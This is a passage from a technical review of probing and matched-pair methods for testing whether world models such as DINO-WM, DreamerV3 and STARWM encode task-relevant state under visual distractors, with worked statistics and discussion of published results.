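\mathbb E\,(p - 0.8\,d)^2 = 1 - 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8^2 = 0.36, \qquad R^2 = 1 - 0.36 = 0.64 .
$$

When a distractor is correlated with the agent's state, a probe can predict that state moderately well from a latent that contains nothing about the agent beyond what the distractor reveals. Testing on held-out episodes with the same correlation does not expose the problem, because the score stays the same. Control tests with shuffled labels or an untrained encoder don't expose it either, since shuffled labels give a score of zero and an untrained encoder may well score lower than the trained one.

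Something similar probably explains why probes could predict joint velocity from DINO-WM's latents, with the correlations reported above of 0.763 for a linear probe and 0.852 for an MLP. DINO-WM's encoder processes each frame separately, and a still image from a simulator does not show how fast an arm is moving. Maes and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining gave the encoder richer visual knowledge. That could help it encode the arm's pose in detail, but the probes must rely on regularities in the data to get from pose to velocity. A scripted routine collected the episodes, so an arm in a given pose was often about to make the same movement.

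Researchers can remove the confound by rendering every state with every distractor. With 200 states and 20 distractor positions, this yields 4,000 images in which the correlation between state and distractor position is exactly zero. A model with memory, such as DreamerV3, needs whole sequences, so researchers would replay the same actions from the same starting state with each distractor.

The probe must then be refitted. The next table compares the old probe with a new one for three latents. The noisy latent contains the distractor's exact position and a noisy copy of the agent's position, with independent noise of variance 0.36.

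| What the latent encodes | $R^2$ on correlated data | Old probe on independent data | New probe on independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor only | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Distractor, and agent with noise | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Distractor and agent exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the noisy latent, the best probe on correlated data computes 0.5 times the noisy reading plus 0.4 times the distractor's position. Using the distractor helps while the correlation holds and causes errors when the correlation disappears. The new probe ignores the distractor, so its score of 0.74 measures what the latent encodes about the agent. Reporting only the old probe's 0.50 would understate this.

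Removing the correlation between the distractor and the agent is not enough if they remain dependent in some other way. If the distractor's position is always the square of the agent's, their correlation can be zero, but a nonlinear probe can still use the distractor's position to infer the agent's distance from the centre. Small samples also create correlations by chance. When each episode has its own fixed background, 20 episodes provide only 20 independent values of any background feature, so its chance correlation with the agent's average position is typically around 0.2, no matter how many frames the episodes contain.

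Recorded data from a real robot cannot be rendered again, but a restricted shuffle of the labels can estimate the size of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method for language models, where a state's place in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the label. It trains control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same place, so the probes can still exploit the place but nothing else. For a world model, one can shuffle the agent's positions among images with nearly the same distractor. In the example, the control probe would reach an $R^2$ of 0.64. With the real labels, a probe on a latent that encodes only the distractor would score no higher, while a probe on the noisy latent would score 0.18 higher.

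## What probes find in models trained amid distractions

The dot world from the opening section comes from *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), which reports one of the first experiments to probe world models under distraction. Sobal and colleagues asked whether JEPAs could replace reconstruction-based models when the only training data are recorded images and actions.

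### The moving dot

Each episode has 17 images of 28 by 28 pixels, in which 16 actions move a blurred dot around a square one unit wide. One action moves the dot by at most 0.14. The distractor is an image $Z_t$, added to the picture of the dot with a brightness factor $\alpha$:

$$
o_t = o_t^{\text{dot}} + \alpha Z_t .
$$

$Z_t$ contains either random pixel values or a photograph. It changes every frame in one condition and only between episodes in the other.

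Sobal and colleagues trained the same encoder and dynamics model on 1 million episodes with each of four objectives: VICReg, SimCLR, reconstruction, and inverse dynamics. The VICReg and SimCLR models were JEPAs. SimCLR is a contrastive objective that trains the model to match its predicted latent to the right image among images from other episodes.

The linear probe uses open-loop rollouts that start from the first image to predict the dot's position at all 17 steps. It was fitted on 300,000 episodes and tested on 10,000. The error is low only if the encoder captures the dot and the dynamics model moves it correctly, so a high error could come from a failure in either.

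When the noise changed with every frame, all four models located the dot well. With fixed noise, both JEPAs failed, whether the background was random pixels or a photograph. Reconstruction still worked up to $\alpha = 1.5$, and inverse dynamics worked throughout. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the JEPAs' failure, because the researchers tried 100 random settings for every type and level of noise. Reconstruction depended heavily on tuning. With settings chosen on clean images, it failed under changing random noise, which the JEPAs handled without retuning.

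The three-dot variant, mentioned earlier for inverse dynamics, gives exact figures. Each dot has its own colour channel, and the table shows the root-mean-square error over the 17 steps:

| Model | Controlled dot | Randomly moving dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |
| Trained directly on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
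| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |

No model can track the randomly moving dot, because the first image is the only one it receives. The error of 0.180 is therefore roughly the best possible for a model that encodes where a dot started but not how it moved. SimCLR's error for the controlled dot, 0.193, is close to this value and equal to its error for the random dot. Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs failed to capture the moving dots. SimCLR's errors would fit equally well if the encoder stored the dot's starting position and the dynamics model failed to update it. A probe on the first latent alone would distinguish these explanations.

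### Noise that changes slowly

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, repeated the experiment with SimCLR and varied how long the noise lasts. Measured from its mean, the noise at each pixel follows

$$
\eta_{t+1} = \rho\,\eta_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\xi_{t+1}, \qquad \tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho},
$$

where $\xi$ is fresh noise and $\tau$ is the number of frames over which the noise remains similar. The probe's error rose steadily with $\tau$ and approached that of random guessing as the noise became fixed. A background therefore doesn't have to be perfectly still to displace the dot, as the polynomial example in the previous section suggested.

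Gulati and Nemenman then changed only the images that the model has to tell apart, drawing them from the same episode instead of from other episodes. A fixed background looks the same in all of these images, so encoding it no longer helps. With this change, the error under fixed noise was close to that of an encoder trained directly on the dot's position. Noise that lasts about as long as an episode remained a weakness, though longer episodes reduced the problem. A stationary target also looks the same throughout an episode, so this loss doesn't train the encoder to keep it, a drawback that the moving-dot test can't detect.

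The same failure occurred, and the same remedy worked, in a different model trained on videos of a real pendulum. One version of the model had a two-dimensional latent, so it could be plotted. Without noise, the latents formed a ring ordered by the pendulum's angle. Under fixed noise, the ring split into a separate cluster for each episode. Within a cluster, the latents still traced an arc that followed the pendulum's motion, but the arcs of different episodes didn't line up.

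A probe fitted to all episodes at once can therefore fail even though each episode's latents still contain information about the motion. Such a failure does show that the latents do not encode position the same way across episodes, which is a serious defect for an agent that has to act in new episodes.

### Relevant variables that JEPAs miss

Later probe results mostly follow the same pattern, including one that Levy and colleagues summarise, in which a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. To explain such results, they compare whole sets of features instead of ranking features one by one. Among the sets $S$ that fit in the latent, an ideally trained JEPA encodes one with the largest

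$$
I\bigl(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\bigr),
$$

the information that the set's current values $Y_t(S)$ give about its next values. For fixed and randomly changing backgrounds, this rule gives the same predictions as the earlier analysis of the loss.

This account also predicts that a JEPA can keep an unpredictable feature, such as the traffic light, if the feature helps predict something else in the set. In controlled image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that probes recovered an unpredictable feature more accurately as it became more useful for predicting others. The earlier table's expected probe results for latent prediction therefore assume that the distractor and the task-relevant objects evolve independently.

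Distractors that move predictably remain a difficult case. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained LeWorldModel on scenes with two balls. One ball bounces by itself, and the agent has to move the other to a target without a collision. The distance between two latents correlated at 0.40 with the difference in the bouncing ball's position, but at −0.0008 with the difference in the controlled ball's position. Both balls matter for this task, so the latent distance failed to reflect something that a planner needs. Distances are weaker evidence than a probe, because a coordinate with a small range can encode a position exactly while hardly affecting the distance. But planners such as DINO-WM's minimise this distance. In the experiments of Hegde and colleagues, by contrast, a linear probe found no trace of predictably moving distractors in LeWorldModel's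 latents, so the outcome seems to depend on the scene.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested a binary cue that matters for the agent's task but that the agent cannot influence. A linear probe recovered the cue from a JEPA's latents with 52% accuracy, close to chance. Larger latents did not help, but adding reward prediction made the cue almost perfectly recoverable at every latent size. The failure doesn't seem specific to cues the agent can't control, since the same JEPA scored 51% on features the agent could control.

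The study also found an exception to the rule that an inverse dynamics loss makes models discard information that actions don't affect. When the recorded actions were mostly the correct responses to the cue, a model trained with this loss retained the cue perfectly, because knowing the cue helps to infer the action. With random actions, probe accuracy fell to chance. Probe results can therefore depend on how the actions in the training data were chosen.

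### NoisyShape

These experiments mostly test whether a latent encodes a position or a binary cue. The NoisyShape study by Zhang and colleagues probes four attributes of one object and tracks three of them through a rollout. The object is a circle, triangle, square or pentagon in one of four colours and one of three sizes, and its position and background change randomly at every step.

Two of the four actions move the colour forwards or backwards through a cycle of four colours. The other two move the object through the cycle of twelve size and shape combinations described earlier.

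The researchers collected 500 episodes of 200 steps with random actions, yielding 100,000 latents for the probes. Each probe is a three-layer neural network that receives all 1,536 numbers of the latent, and the results are averages over three training runs of each world model. The researchers used another 200 episodes to test rollouts of 15 steps. The simulator's rules determine the correct colour, shape and size after any sequence of actions, so scoring the rollouts requires no new images. They did not probe position after a rollout because the position 15 steps later is independent of the current image.

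The chance error for position takes a short calculation. The object must fit inside the image, so its centre keeps a margin $m$ from every edge, and each coordinate is uniform on $[m, 1-m]$. The best constant guess is the centre of the image. A uniform variable on an interval of width $w$ has variance $w^2/12$, so the expected squared error over both coordinates is

$$
2 \cdot \frac{(1-2m)^2}{12} = \frac{(1-2m)^2}{6} .
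$$

The three sizes have radii of 6.4, 11.52 and 16.64 pixels in a 64-pixel image, which gives margins of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. All sizes are equally common in the long run, so the chance error is

$$
\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.80^2}{6} + \frac{0.64^2}{6} + \frac{0.48^2}{6}\right)
= \frac{0.1067 + 0.0683 + 0.0384}{3} \approx 0.0711 .
$$

Knowing the object's size doesn't improve the guess, because the centre is the best guess for every size.

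The next table gives accuracies in per cent and squared errors for position. The model in its fourth row is DreamerV3 with STARWM's attention module but none of STARWM's other additions.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Size | Position error | Colour, 15 steps | Shape, 15 steps | Size, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 0.071 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 99.9 | 69.4 | 98.9 | 0.006 | 99.7 | 29.0 | 87.5 |
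| R2-Dreamer | 99.4 | 37.9 | 74.5 | 0.028 | 71.4 | 25.4 | 33.3 |
| DreamerV3 with attention | 100.0 | 93.0 | 99.9 | 0.060 | 99.9 | 56.2 | 99.7 |
| STARWM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.066 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

All the models score above 99% on colour at encoding, but without a result for an untrained encoder we can't tell how much of that is due to training. Their shape accuracy differs clearly. R2-Dreamer scores 37.9% on shape at encoding, and after 15 predicted steps its accuracy for both shape and size is at chance.

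### Why DreamerV3 loses shape and keeps colour

A probe can locate the object from DreamerV3's representations with a squared error of 0.006, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 5 pixels, less than the radius of the smallest object. The object's position is unpredictable and affects nothing else in this world, so encoding it this accurately helps the model reconstruct the current image but doesn't improve its predictions. A probe's success in locating an object is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction-based model has selected what matters for prediction.

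The reconstruction loss explains much of the difference between colour and shape, because it penalises a wrong colour more heavily than a wrong shape. A two-object version of the test supports this. Zhang and colleagues put a large and a small shape in the same image, and the probe on DreamerV3 identified the small one in only 40% of cases. The same probe on STARWM's latents reached about 99%, so the small shape was clearly visible.

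Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of shape as a misallocation of capacity, but the latent nominally has plenty of room. The 48 combinations of colour, shape and size take less than 6 bits, and the stochastic part of DreamerV3's latent can hold 160 bits (32 variables with 32 possible values each). The KL terms can make the usable capacity much smaller, but a lack of room probably still matters less than how much each attribute influences the training loss.

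During a rollout, the model also has to update each attribute from the actions alone. A model that remembered the starting attributes but ignored the actions would score at chance for colour and size after 15 steps, because after 15 random actions the current value is almost independent of the starting one. DreamerV3's 99.7% for colour therefore shows that it applies the actions correctly over the whole rollout.

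Shape changes more slowly, so the same model would do better than chance. Let $D$ be the net number of forward steps through the cycle of twelve. If the starting size is random, the shape is the same after 15 actions with probability

$$
P(D = 0) + \tfrac{2}{3}P(|D| = 1) + \tfrac{1}{3}P(|D| = 2) \approx 0.14 + 0.18 + 0.07 \approx 0.40 .
$$

A model that starts with DreamerV3's 69.4% accuracy and never updates its estimate of the shape would score about 34% after 15 steps, if its initial errors are spread evenly over the other shapes. DreamerV3 scored 29.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.65 points between runs. The rollout seems to lose even the partial information about shape that the encoder supplied.

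The researchers apparently trained the probe only on encoded latents, so the shape could also be present in the rollout in a form the probe can't decode. But the probe can still decode colour, and mostly size, from the same rollouts, so a general mismatch is unlikely.

### Easier and more predictable versions

Simpler versions of the environment show which distraction causes the damage. The table gives the accuracy for shape:

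| Environment | DreamerV3, encoded | DreamerV3, 15 steps | STARWM, encoded | STARWM, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background, fixed position | 100.0 | 100.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Plain background, random position | 99.9 | 67.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random video frames, random position | 69.4 | 29.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Sequential video, random position | 78.0 | 27.0 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

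DreamerV3 can encode and predict the shape perfectly when nothing else varies unpredictably. Random position alone leaves the encoding almost intact but reduces accuracy by a third after 15 rollout steps, so probing only the encoded latents would miss the problem. Video backgrounds damage both the encoding and the rollout. Playing the video in order seems to help the encoding slightly, though results vary enough between runs that the difference could be small, and it doesn't help the rollout.

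STARWM's high position error could mean that the model cannot encode positions at all. To check, Zhang and colleagues made the object move in a straight line and bounce off the edges. Positions now range from 0.05 to 0.95, so the chance error is $0.9^2/6 = 0.135$. STARWM's error was 0.0008 at encoding and 0.0150 after 15 steps, so it can encode positions when they are predictable. DreamerV3 was more accurate, with errors of 0.0003 and 0.0034. After 15 steps, STARWM was typically off by about 8 pixels and DreamerV3 by about 4.

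In this version the background came from a pool of 20 video frames, and a probe had to identify the frame. It was right 82.4% of the time with DreamerV3's latents and 5.0% of the time with STARWM's, which is chance. This is the study's most direct evidence that DreamerV3 stores the background and STARWM does not, at least in any form that a three-layer network can read.

The researchers credit STARWM's separate background stream with filtering out random positions. But in the main experiment, adding only the attention module to DreamerV3 raised the position error to 0.060, so the attention module appears to filter out positions too.

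### An object that the agent cannot move

In another version, Zhang and colleagues added a second object whose colour and position stay fixed within each episode. No action affects this object, so inverse dynamics does not train STARWM to encode it. A probe still recovered its position from STARWM's latents with an $R^2$ of 0.80 when the background frames were random, but only 0.13 when the background was sequential video. The temporal contrast loss accounts for the difference, as it did for the fixed target in the Reacher task.

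The explanation doesn't cover the object's colour, which the probe recovered almost perfectly against both backgrounds. Diffuse attention could produce this pattern, because an average over much of the image may show that a cyan object is present but not where it is. A model that encodes an object's colour but not its position would be of little use for controlling an arm that has to reach the object.

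The way the probe data is split also matters most in this experiment. The appendix describes a random split of 70% for training and 30% for testing, "stratified by label", so each class makes up the same share of both parts. The appendix doesn't specify whether the split was by frame, but it probably was, because researchers usually stratify individual frames and an episode of 200 steps contains nearly every shape and colour. Frames from one episode would then appear in both parts, and a probe could learn to identify each episode and memorise where its fixed object was, as a diagnostic decoder can.

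The rollout scores come from the 200 separate episodes, so recognising familiar episodes can't explain them. With random backgrounds, the $R^2$ after 15 steps was still 0.78 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.76 for the vertical. With sequential video, it was −0.23 and −0.18. The drop from 0.13 may mean that the rollout lost what little the latent contained, or that the 0.13 came from recognising episodes. STARWM's 99.6% accuracy for shape after 15 steps also comes from separate episodes, and a split by frame could only have raised DreamerV3's 69.4%.

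### A test built by the designers of the winning model

Zhang and colleagues designed both NoisyShape and STARWM, and the environment suits the model well. Every action immediately and visibly changes the object, and nothing else in the image responds to actions, so the signal for an inverse dynamics loss is about as clear as it could be.

The researchers also tested what happens without some of these advantages. In the delayed-action test described earlier, a delay of one step cut the probe's accuracy on STARWM's latents to 38.5% for shape and 47.6% for size. Shifting the loss restored both to more than 99%, but that correction requires knowing the delay. In another test, the researchers replaced the object's plain colours with textures cut from the background videos and made the object half-transparent. The probe could then barely read shape at encoding from either model's latents, with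 an accuracy of 35.4% for STARWM and 34.7% for DreamerV3. It read size more accurately from DreamerV3's latents (85.7%) than from STARWM's (78.6%), but after 15 steps STARWM was ahead, with 69.8% against 39.5%.

The competing models ran with their recommended default settings. Tuning helped reconstruction considerably in the moving-dot experiment, so a DreamerV3 tuned for random backgrounds might retain more of the shape than the current 69.4%. It would need a large improvement to match STARWM on this test, and no independent group has tried this yet.

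## Comparing the same state under different backgrounds and colours

A probe can miss a distractor's effect on the latent, as in the earlier example of a coordinate that holds $p + 0.1\,d$ instead of the block's position $p$, where $d$ is the distractor's position. A matched pair shows this effect directly, because any difference between its two latents comes from the distractor. In a simulator, researchers can make a matched pair by rendering the same state twice with different distractors. They don't need labels for the state variables, but they have to decide which properties count as distractors.

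### Distance between matched latents

Let $z(s, b)$ be the encoded latent of state $s$ with background $b$. A useful measure is the ratio

$$
\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert z(s,b) - z(s,b')\rVert}{\mathbb E\,\lVert z(s,b) - z(s',b)\rVert} .
$$

The numerator measures how far the latent moves when only the background changes, and the denominator measures how far it moves when only the state changes. Without the denominator, multiplying all the latents by 0.01 would improve an encoder's score. A ratio of 0 means the background has no effect on the latent, while a ratio of 1 means changing the background moves the latent as far as changing the state. For the coordinate $p + 0.1\,d$, the ratio is 0.1 if $p$ and $d$ have the same distribution.

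Even a ratio of 0.1 can be too high. If positions are spread evenly over 500 pixels, two random positions differ by 167 pixels on average, so a ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 17 pixels. That is almost as large as the 20-pixel tolerance for success in Push-T. It therefore helps to also compute the denominator from states that differ only by the task's tolerance.

A small matched distance does limit the harm to planning. If no latent is longer than $H$, moving the final latent by a distance $\delta$ changes the planning cost by at most $4H\delta$, as Toso and colleagues show. (Their guarantee for whole rollouts assumes that the encoder already places matched states close together, which is what this test is meant to check.)

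A large matched distance, however, may be harmless. We can split the latent into an average $\mu$ and three parts that each average to zero:

$$
z(s,b) = \mu + f(s) + h(b) + k(s,b).
$$

The term $h(b)$ shifts all latents with background $b$ by the same amount. If the goal image has the same background and the dynamics model carries the shift forward unchanged, the shift cancels when the planner subtracts the goal latent. If the goal image shows the old background, the shift remains, and the planner may head for the wrong state. The term $k(s,b)$ changes the distances between states, so it doesn't cancel in either case. To estimate $k(s,b)$, researchers can encode the same set of states under each background, subtract each background's mean latent, and compare the matched pairs again.

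### Finding the matching clean image

Nearest-neighbour retrieval tests whether the latent of an altered image is closer to the latent of its own clean version than to those of other clean images. With 400 clean candidates, random guessing succeeds 0.25% of the time.

The number of candidates affects how strict the test is. Suppose the latent is the dot's position, $N$ candidate dots are spread evenly over the unit square, and the distractor shifts the dot's apparent position by $\delta$. Retrieval succeeds if no other candidate lies within $\delta$ of the shifted position. Ignoring the edges of the square, the probability of this is

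$$
P(\text{correct}) \approx e^{-\pi N \delta^2} .
$$

With 400 candidates, a shift of 0.01 gives 88% correct retrieval and a shift of 0.03 gives 32%. With 40 candidates, a shift of 0.03 gives 89%. A retrieval score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates and roughly how similar they are.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two latents and ignores their lengths. If a background doubled the length of every latent, cosine retrieval would still be perfect, but the straight-line distance to a goal latent could change greatly.

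### Transferring a probe

Researchers can also train a probe on clean images and test it on altered ones without retraining. If it fails, a second probe trained on altered images helps show whether the variable is lost or only encoded differently, as it does for predicted latents.

Suppose the latent for a clean image is $(x, y)$, the dot's coordinates, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The clean probe for $x$ reads the first number. The next table shows the effects of different changes that a new background could make to the latent.

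| Latent under the new background | Clean probe, $R^2$ | Clean probe, $r$ | Refitted probe, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x, y)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x + 2, y)$ | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| $(-y, x)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent noise with variance 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the clean probe's correlation shows that only an offset has changed. In the third row, the latent has rotated by 90 degrees, and the clean probe performs exactly as badly as on pure noise. Only the refitted probe shows that the latent still encodes the position.

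A single probe trained on both backgrounds tests whether the model encodes the state the same way under each. For the rotated latent, the best shared linear probe averages the two numbers and reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.5, although separate probes would each reach 1. Gulati and Nemenman's pendulum latents, whose arcs did not line up between episodes, showed a similar pattern.

A planner cannot refit anything when the background changes. Its dynamics model, like the transferred probe, was trained on one set of latents, so planning can fail if the new background changes how the latents encode the state, even if no information is missing.

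Shen and colleagues' experiments seem to include a case of this. One of their comparison models, DINOv2-WM, has a frozen image encoder followed by a trainable projector and dynamics model. On clean images of a two-room navigation task, it reached the goal in 98.0% of trials. With one moving distractor, success fell to 47.3%, but retraining the projector and dynamics model on such images raised it to 93.3%. The encoder had not changed, so its features must already have contained enough information. Retraining did not help in Push-T, where success with one distractor was 12.0% before and 10.7% after.

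### Changed backgrounds in PointMaze

Toso and colleagues tested planning in PointMaze, where the agent applies forces to a ball to move it to a goal. They trained DINO-WM and their own bisimulation model on 2,000 random trajectories and changed the scene's appearance only at test time. The bisimulation model adds a small trained encoder on top of DINO-WM's frozen one. They also trained a version of DINO-WM with randomised backgrounds in 40% of the data, keeping each background fixed within its trajectory. The table gives success rates over 50 pairs of start and goal positions.

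| Background at test time | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, randomised training | Bisimulation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Slight change | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Colour gradient | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Large colour change | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Large colour-gradient change | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Moving dots | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A success rate $p$ from $n$ independent trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50 trials, that is 0.057 for a rate of 0.80 and 0.071 for a rate of 0.48. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

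| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, unchanged and large gradient | 0.32 | 0.091 | 3.5 |
| DINO-WM with randomised training, unchanged and large gradient | 0.18 | 0.087 | 2.1 |
| Bisimulation model, highest and lowest rates | 0.10 | 0.078 | 1.3 |
| Large gradient, bisimulation model and DINO-WM | 0.30 | 0.092 | 3.3 |
| Large gradient, bisimulation model and DINO-WM with randomised training | 0.14 | 0.090 | 1.6 |

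DINO-WM's drop under the large gradient is too large to be due to chance in the choice of trials. The bisimulation model's rates are consistent with background having no effect. Its advantage over randomised training is less certain, because a difference of 0.14 could easily arise by chance with so few trials. These errors also do not include variation between training runs.

If all conditions used the same 50 start and goal pairs, a paired comparison would be more informative. Randomised training led to 41 successes with the unchanged background and 32 with the large gradient, a net loss of nine. If nine episodes changed from success to failure and none the other way, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 0.004$. If 15 changed from success to failure and six from failure to success, the net loss is the same but $p = 0.08$.

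A model can have a constant success rate and still perform poorly. When Toso and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with SimDINOv2, another pretrained encoder, the bisimulation model succeeded in 36% to 42% of trials under every condition. It was as robust to the background as the DINOv2 version but only about half as successful. Without any pretrained encoder, its success rate fell from 68% on the original background to 26% under the large colour change, so the bisimulation loss does not produce robustness by itself.

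Toso and colleagues also plotted latents for the same three states under three backgrounds, using the two directions in which the latents varied most. DINOv2's latents separated clearly by background. So did the bisimulation model's latents after 50 epochs of training, the number used for the success rates above. After 90 epochs, the bisimulation model's latents clustered better by state. The last 40 of those epochs used a regulariser that allowed variation in the leading direction to shrink.

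The model may therefore have planned well even though its latents still encoded the background. This could happen if the background mostly shifts all the latents by the same amount, or if the planner's choice depends on other directions in the latent space. Nine points in two dimensions aren't enough to tell, because the planner compares 6,272 numbers. The scaled distance ratio over many states would be a better measure.

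### Where the planner goes wrong

The success rates do not locate the fault, because a planner can miss the goal for at least three reasons:

| Faulty part | What the new background does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | It removes the ball's position from the latent or changes how the latent encodes it. | Apply transferred and refitted probes to encoded latents. |
| Dynamics model | The encoded latent contains the position, but predictions from it go wrong. | Replay recorded actions and compare predicted with encoded latents, using the same probe on both. |
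| Goal comparison | Position survives encoding and prediction, but the distance to the goal latent reflects the background. | Rank encoded images by latent distance and by true distance to the goal, without using the dynamics model. |

If the encoder represents the position differently when the background or colour changes, the dynamics model will usually fail too, because the new latents are unlike those it trained on.

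Retraining one part of a model and keeping the rest fixed gives some evidence about why it fails. Randomised training left DINO-WM's frozen image encoder and its formula for the distance to the goal unchanged. Yet under the milder colour gradient, it raised success from 0.60 to 0.82, a gain of 2.5 standard errors. The frozen features must therefore have contained enough information for planning, and the original dynamics model probably failed to use it. Under the large gradient, the gain from 0.48 to 0.64 is only 1.6 standard errors, and success remains well below its level in the original environment. The encoder or the goal comparison may also contribute to the failures in that case.

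In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the dynamics model's failures to detect unfamiliar objects. Their robot has to move a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. They trained DINO-WM on 500 trajectories and then added objects to the scene that were not in the training data, such as a kettle and a cardboard box.

The method first rolls out a familiar action plan and decodes the predicted latents into images, where unfamiliar objects tend to warp or vanish within a few steps. A vision-language model compares the first frame with the fifth and lists the objects that have vanished or warped. A segmentation model finds their outlines, and an inpainting model fills those areas with plausible background. DINO-WM then predicts again from the edited image, and the method pastes the removed objects back into the predicted frames at the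 right depth. Finally, a vision-language model selects a plan that looks safe and successful.

The original and edited images form an approximate matched pair. Chen and colleagues removed the unfamiliar objects from both the predicted and the real images before comparing them, to see whether those objects had affected the rest of the prediction. Structural similarity was 0.63 for predictions from the original image and 0.79 for those from the edited one, so the distractors had also made the predictions of the robot and the familiar objects less accurate. In one example, the model predicted that a failed attempt to pick up the pepper would succeed.

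The decoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the distortions, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80 trajectories that included distractors. The objects were also visible at the start of the rollout, which suggests that the encoder captured them and the dynamics model failed to preserve them.

Task success rose from two out of ten trials to seven out of ten, and the collision rate fell from 0.40 to 0.10. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided $p$ of about 0.07 for the difference in success, so the result is promising but needs more trials. The method handles only static objects. It identifies what is unfamiliar, which may be relevant to the task, so it would also remove an unfamiliar target. It would miss a familiar distractor that the model predicts well, even if that distractor distorted the distance to the goal.

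### Colour controls in stable-worldmodel

*stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced a software platform that makes matched pairs easier to produce. The platform contains 16 environments, each with 6 to 17 adjustable properties. The table lists the colour controls for some of these environments.

| Environment | Adjustable colours |
|---|---|
| Push-T | Agent, block, goal, background |
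| Two-Room | Agent, goal, background, door, wall, wall border |
| Cube manipulation | Robot arm, cube, floor |
| Reacher | Arm, target, floor |
| Ball in cup | Agent, ball, target, floor |
| Finger spinning | Finger, spinner, target, floor |

The three-dimensional environments also allow lighting changes. Researchers can sample new values at each reset or set them explicitly. To build a matched pair, they can reset the environment twice with the same positions and change only the background colour. A colour that changes only at resets is a slow feature, so these controls do not replace tests with background videos or randomly changing frames.

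The starts and goals for the unchanged condition need to be chosen carefully, as the platform's first published results show. DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T was 94.0% without changes, 18.0% with a new agent or block colour, and 10.0% with a new background colour. However, the 94.0% was measured on states from expert demonstrations. On states from a random policy, success was only 12.0% even without a colour change, so the choice of starts and goals could account for most of the apparent effect of colour.

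*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the platform, lists the same three scores for DINO-WM, along with a success rate of 20.0% without visual changes. Changing the agent's or block's colour barely affects that rate. Changing the background lowers it to 10.0%, a drop of about 1.4 standard errors if each figure comes from 50 trials.

The same comparison gives much stronger evidence for two other models. LeWorldModel and PLDM both succeeded in 50.8% of trials without changes. LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 12.0% when the agent had a new colour, 22.0% when the block did and 6.0% when the background did. PLDM's fell to 8.0%, 18.0% and 6.0%, respectively.

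In tests with 256 trajectories per condition, Maes and colleagues found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both LeWorldModel and PLDM. Larger prediction errors on altered images would therefore not be enough to show that the dynamics model caused a plan to fail.

### When colour identifies the target

Colour is a distractor in all these tests, but it becomes relevant if the instruction is to move the red ball and the scene also contains a blue one. Shen and colleagues built the ConfigWM model for this situation. It receives an image and a short query, such as "red ball", and encodes the scene according to the query.

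Each frame has nine versions, with zero to eight of the pasted-in distractors described earlier, which replay motion from other episodes. The environments are Two-Room, Push-T and the cube task. In the cube task, each distractor is an entire scene with its own arm, and the scenes appear side by side in a grid. Adding the first distractor therefore also shrinks the relevant scene, so the clean and cluttered images differ in the size of that scene as well as in the number of distractors.

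ConfigWM's encoder starts from DINOv2. Three layers from a language model combine DINOv2's features of a cluttered image with a query. Shen and colleagues train the encoder to match the result to a frozen DINOv2's features of a clean image that shows only the object named in the query and its context. The loss is contrastive and uses the same cluttered image with a different query as a negative example. They then freeze the encoder and jointly train a dynamics model and a projector that reduces the encoder's output to 192 numbers.

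The encoder is therefore trained to do what the matched-pair tests measure. A good result on those tests confirms that the training worked, but is not evidence that a model would learn this invariance without clean targets. Testing on episodes and kinds of distractor that the encoder was not trained on would show how far the invariance extends.

Shen and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 frames and tested them on 400 frames from other episodes. As the number of distractors rose from zero to eight, the average correlation between the probes' predictions and the true physical variables fell by 0.005 for ConfigWM and by 0.497 for the baselines. They fitted new probes for each number of distractors, so the experiment tests whether the variables remain linearly readable, not whether the models encoded them differently as distractors were added.

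The baselines' fall may also exaggerate their loss of information, because they receive no query. The dataset balances the target's colour across episodes. If the probed frames share this balance, a single Two-Room image with nine balls does not reveal which ball is the target. Even from a latent that contains all nine positions exactly, the best linear guess is then their average. For independent positions with equal variance, the average correlates with the target's position at

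$$
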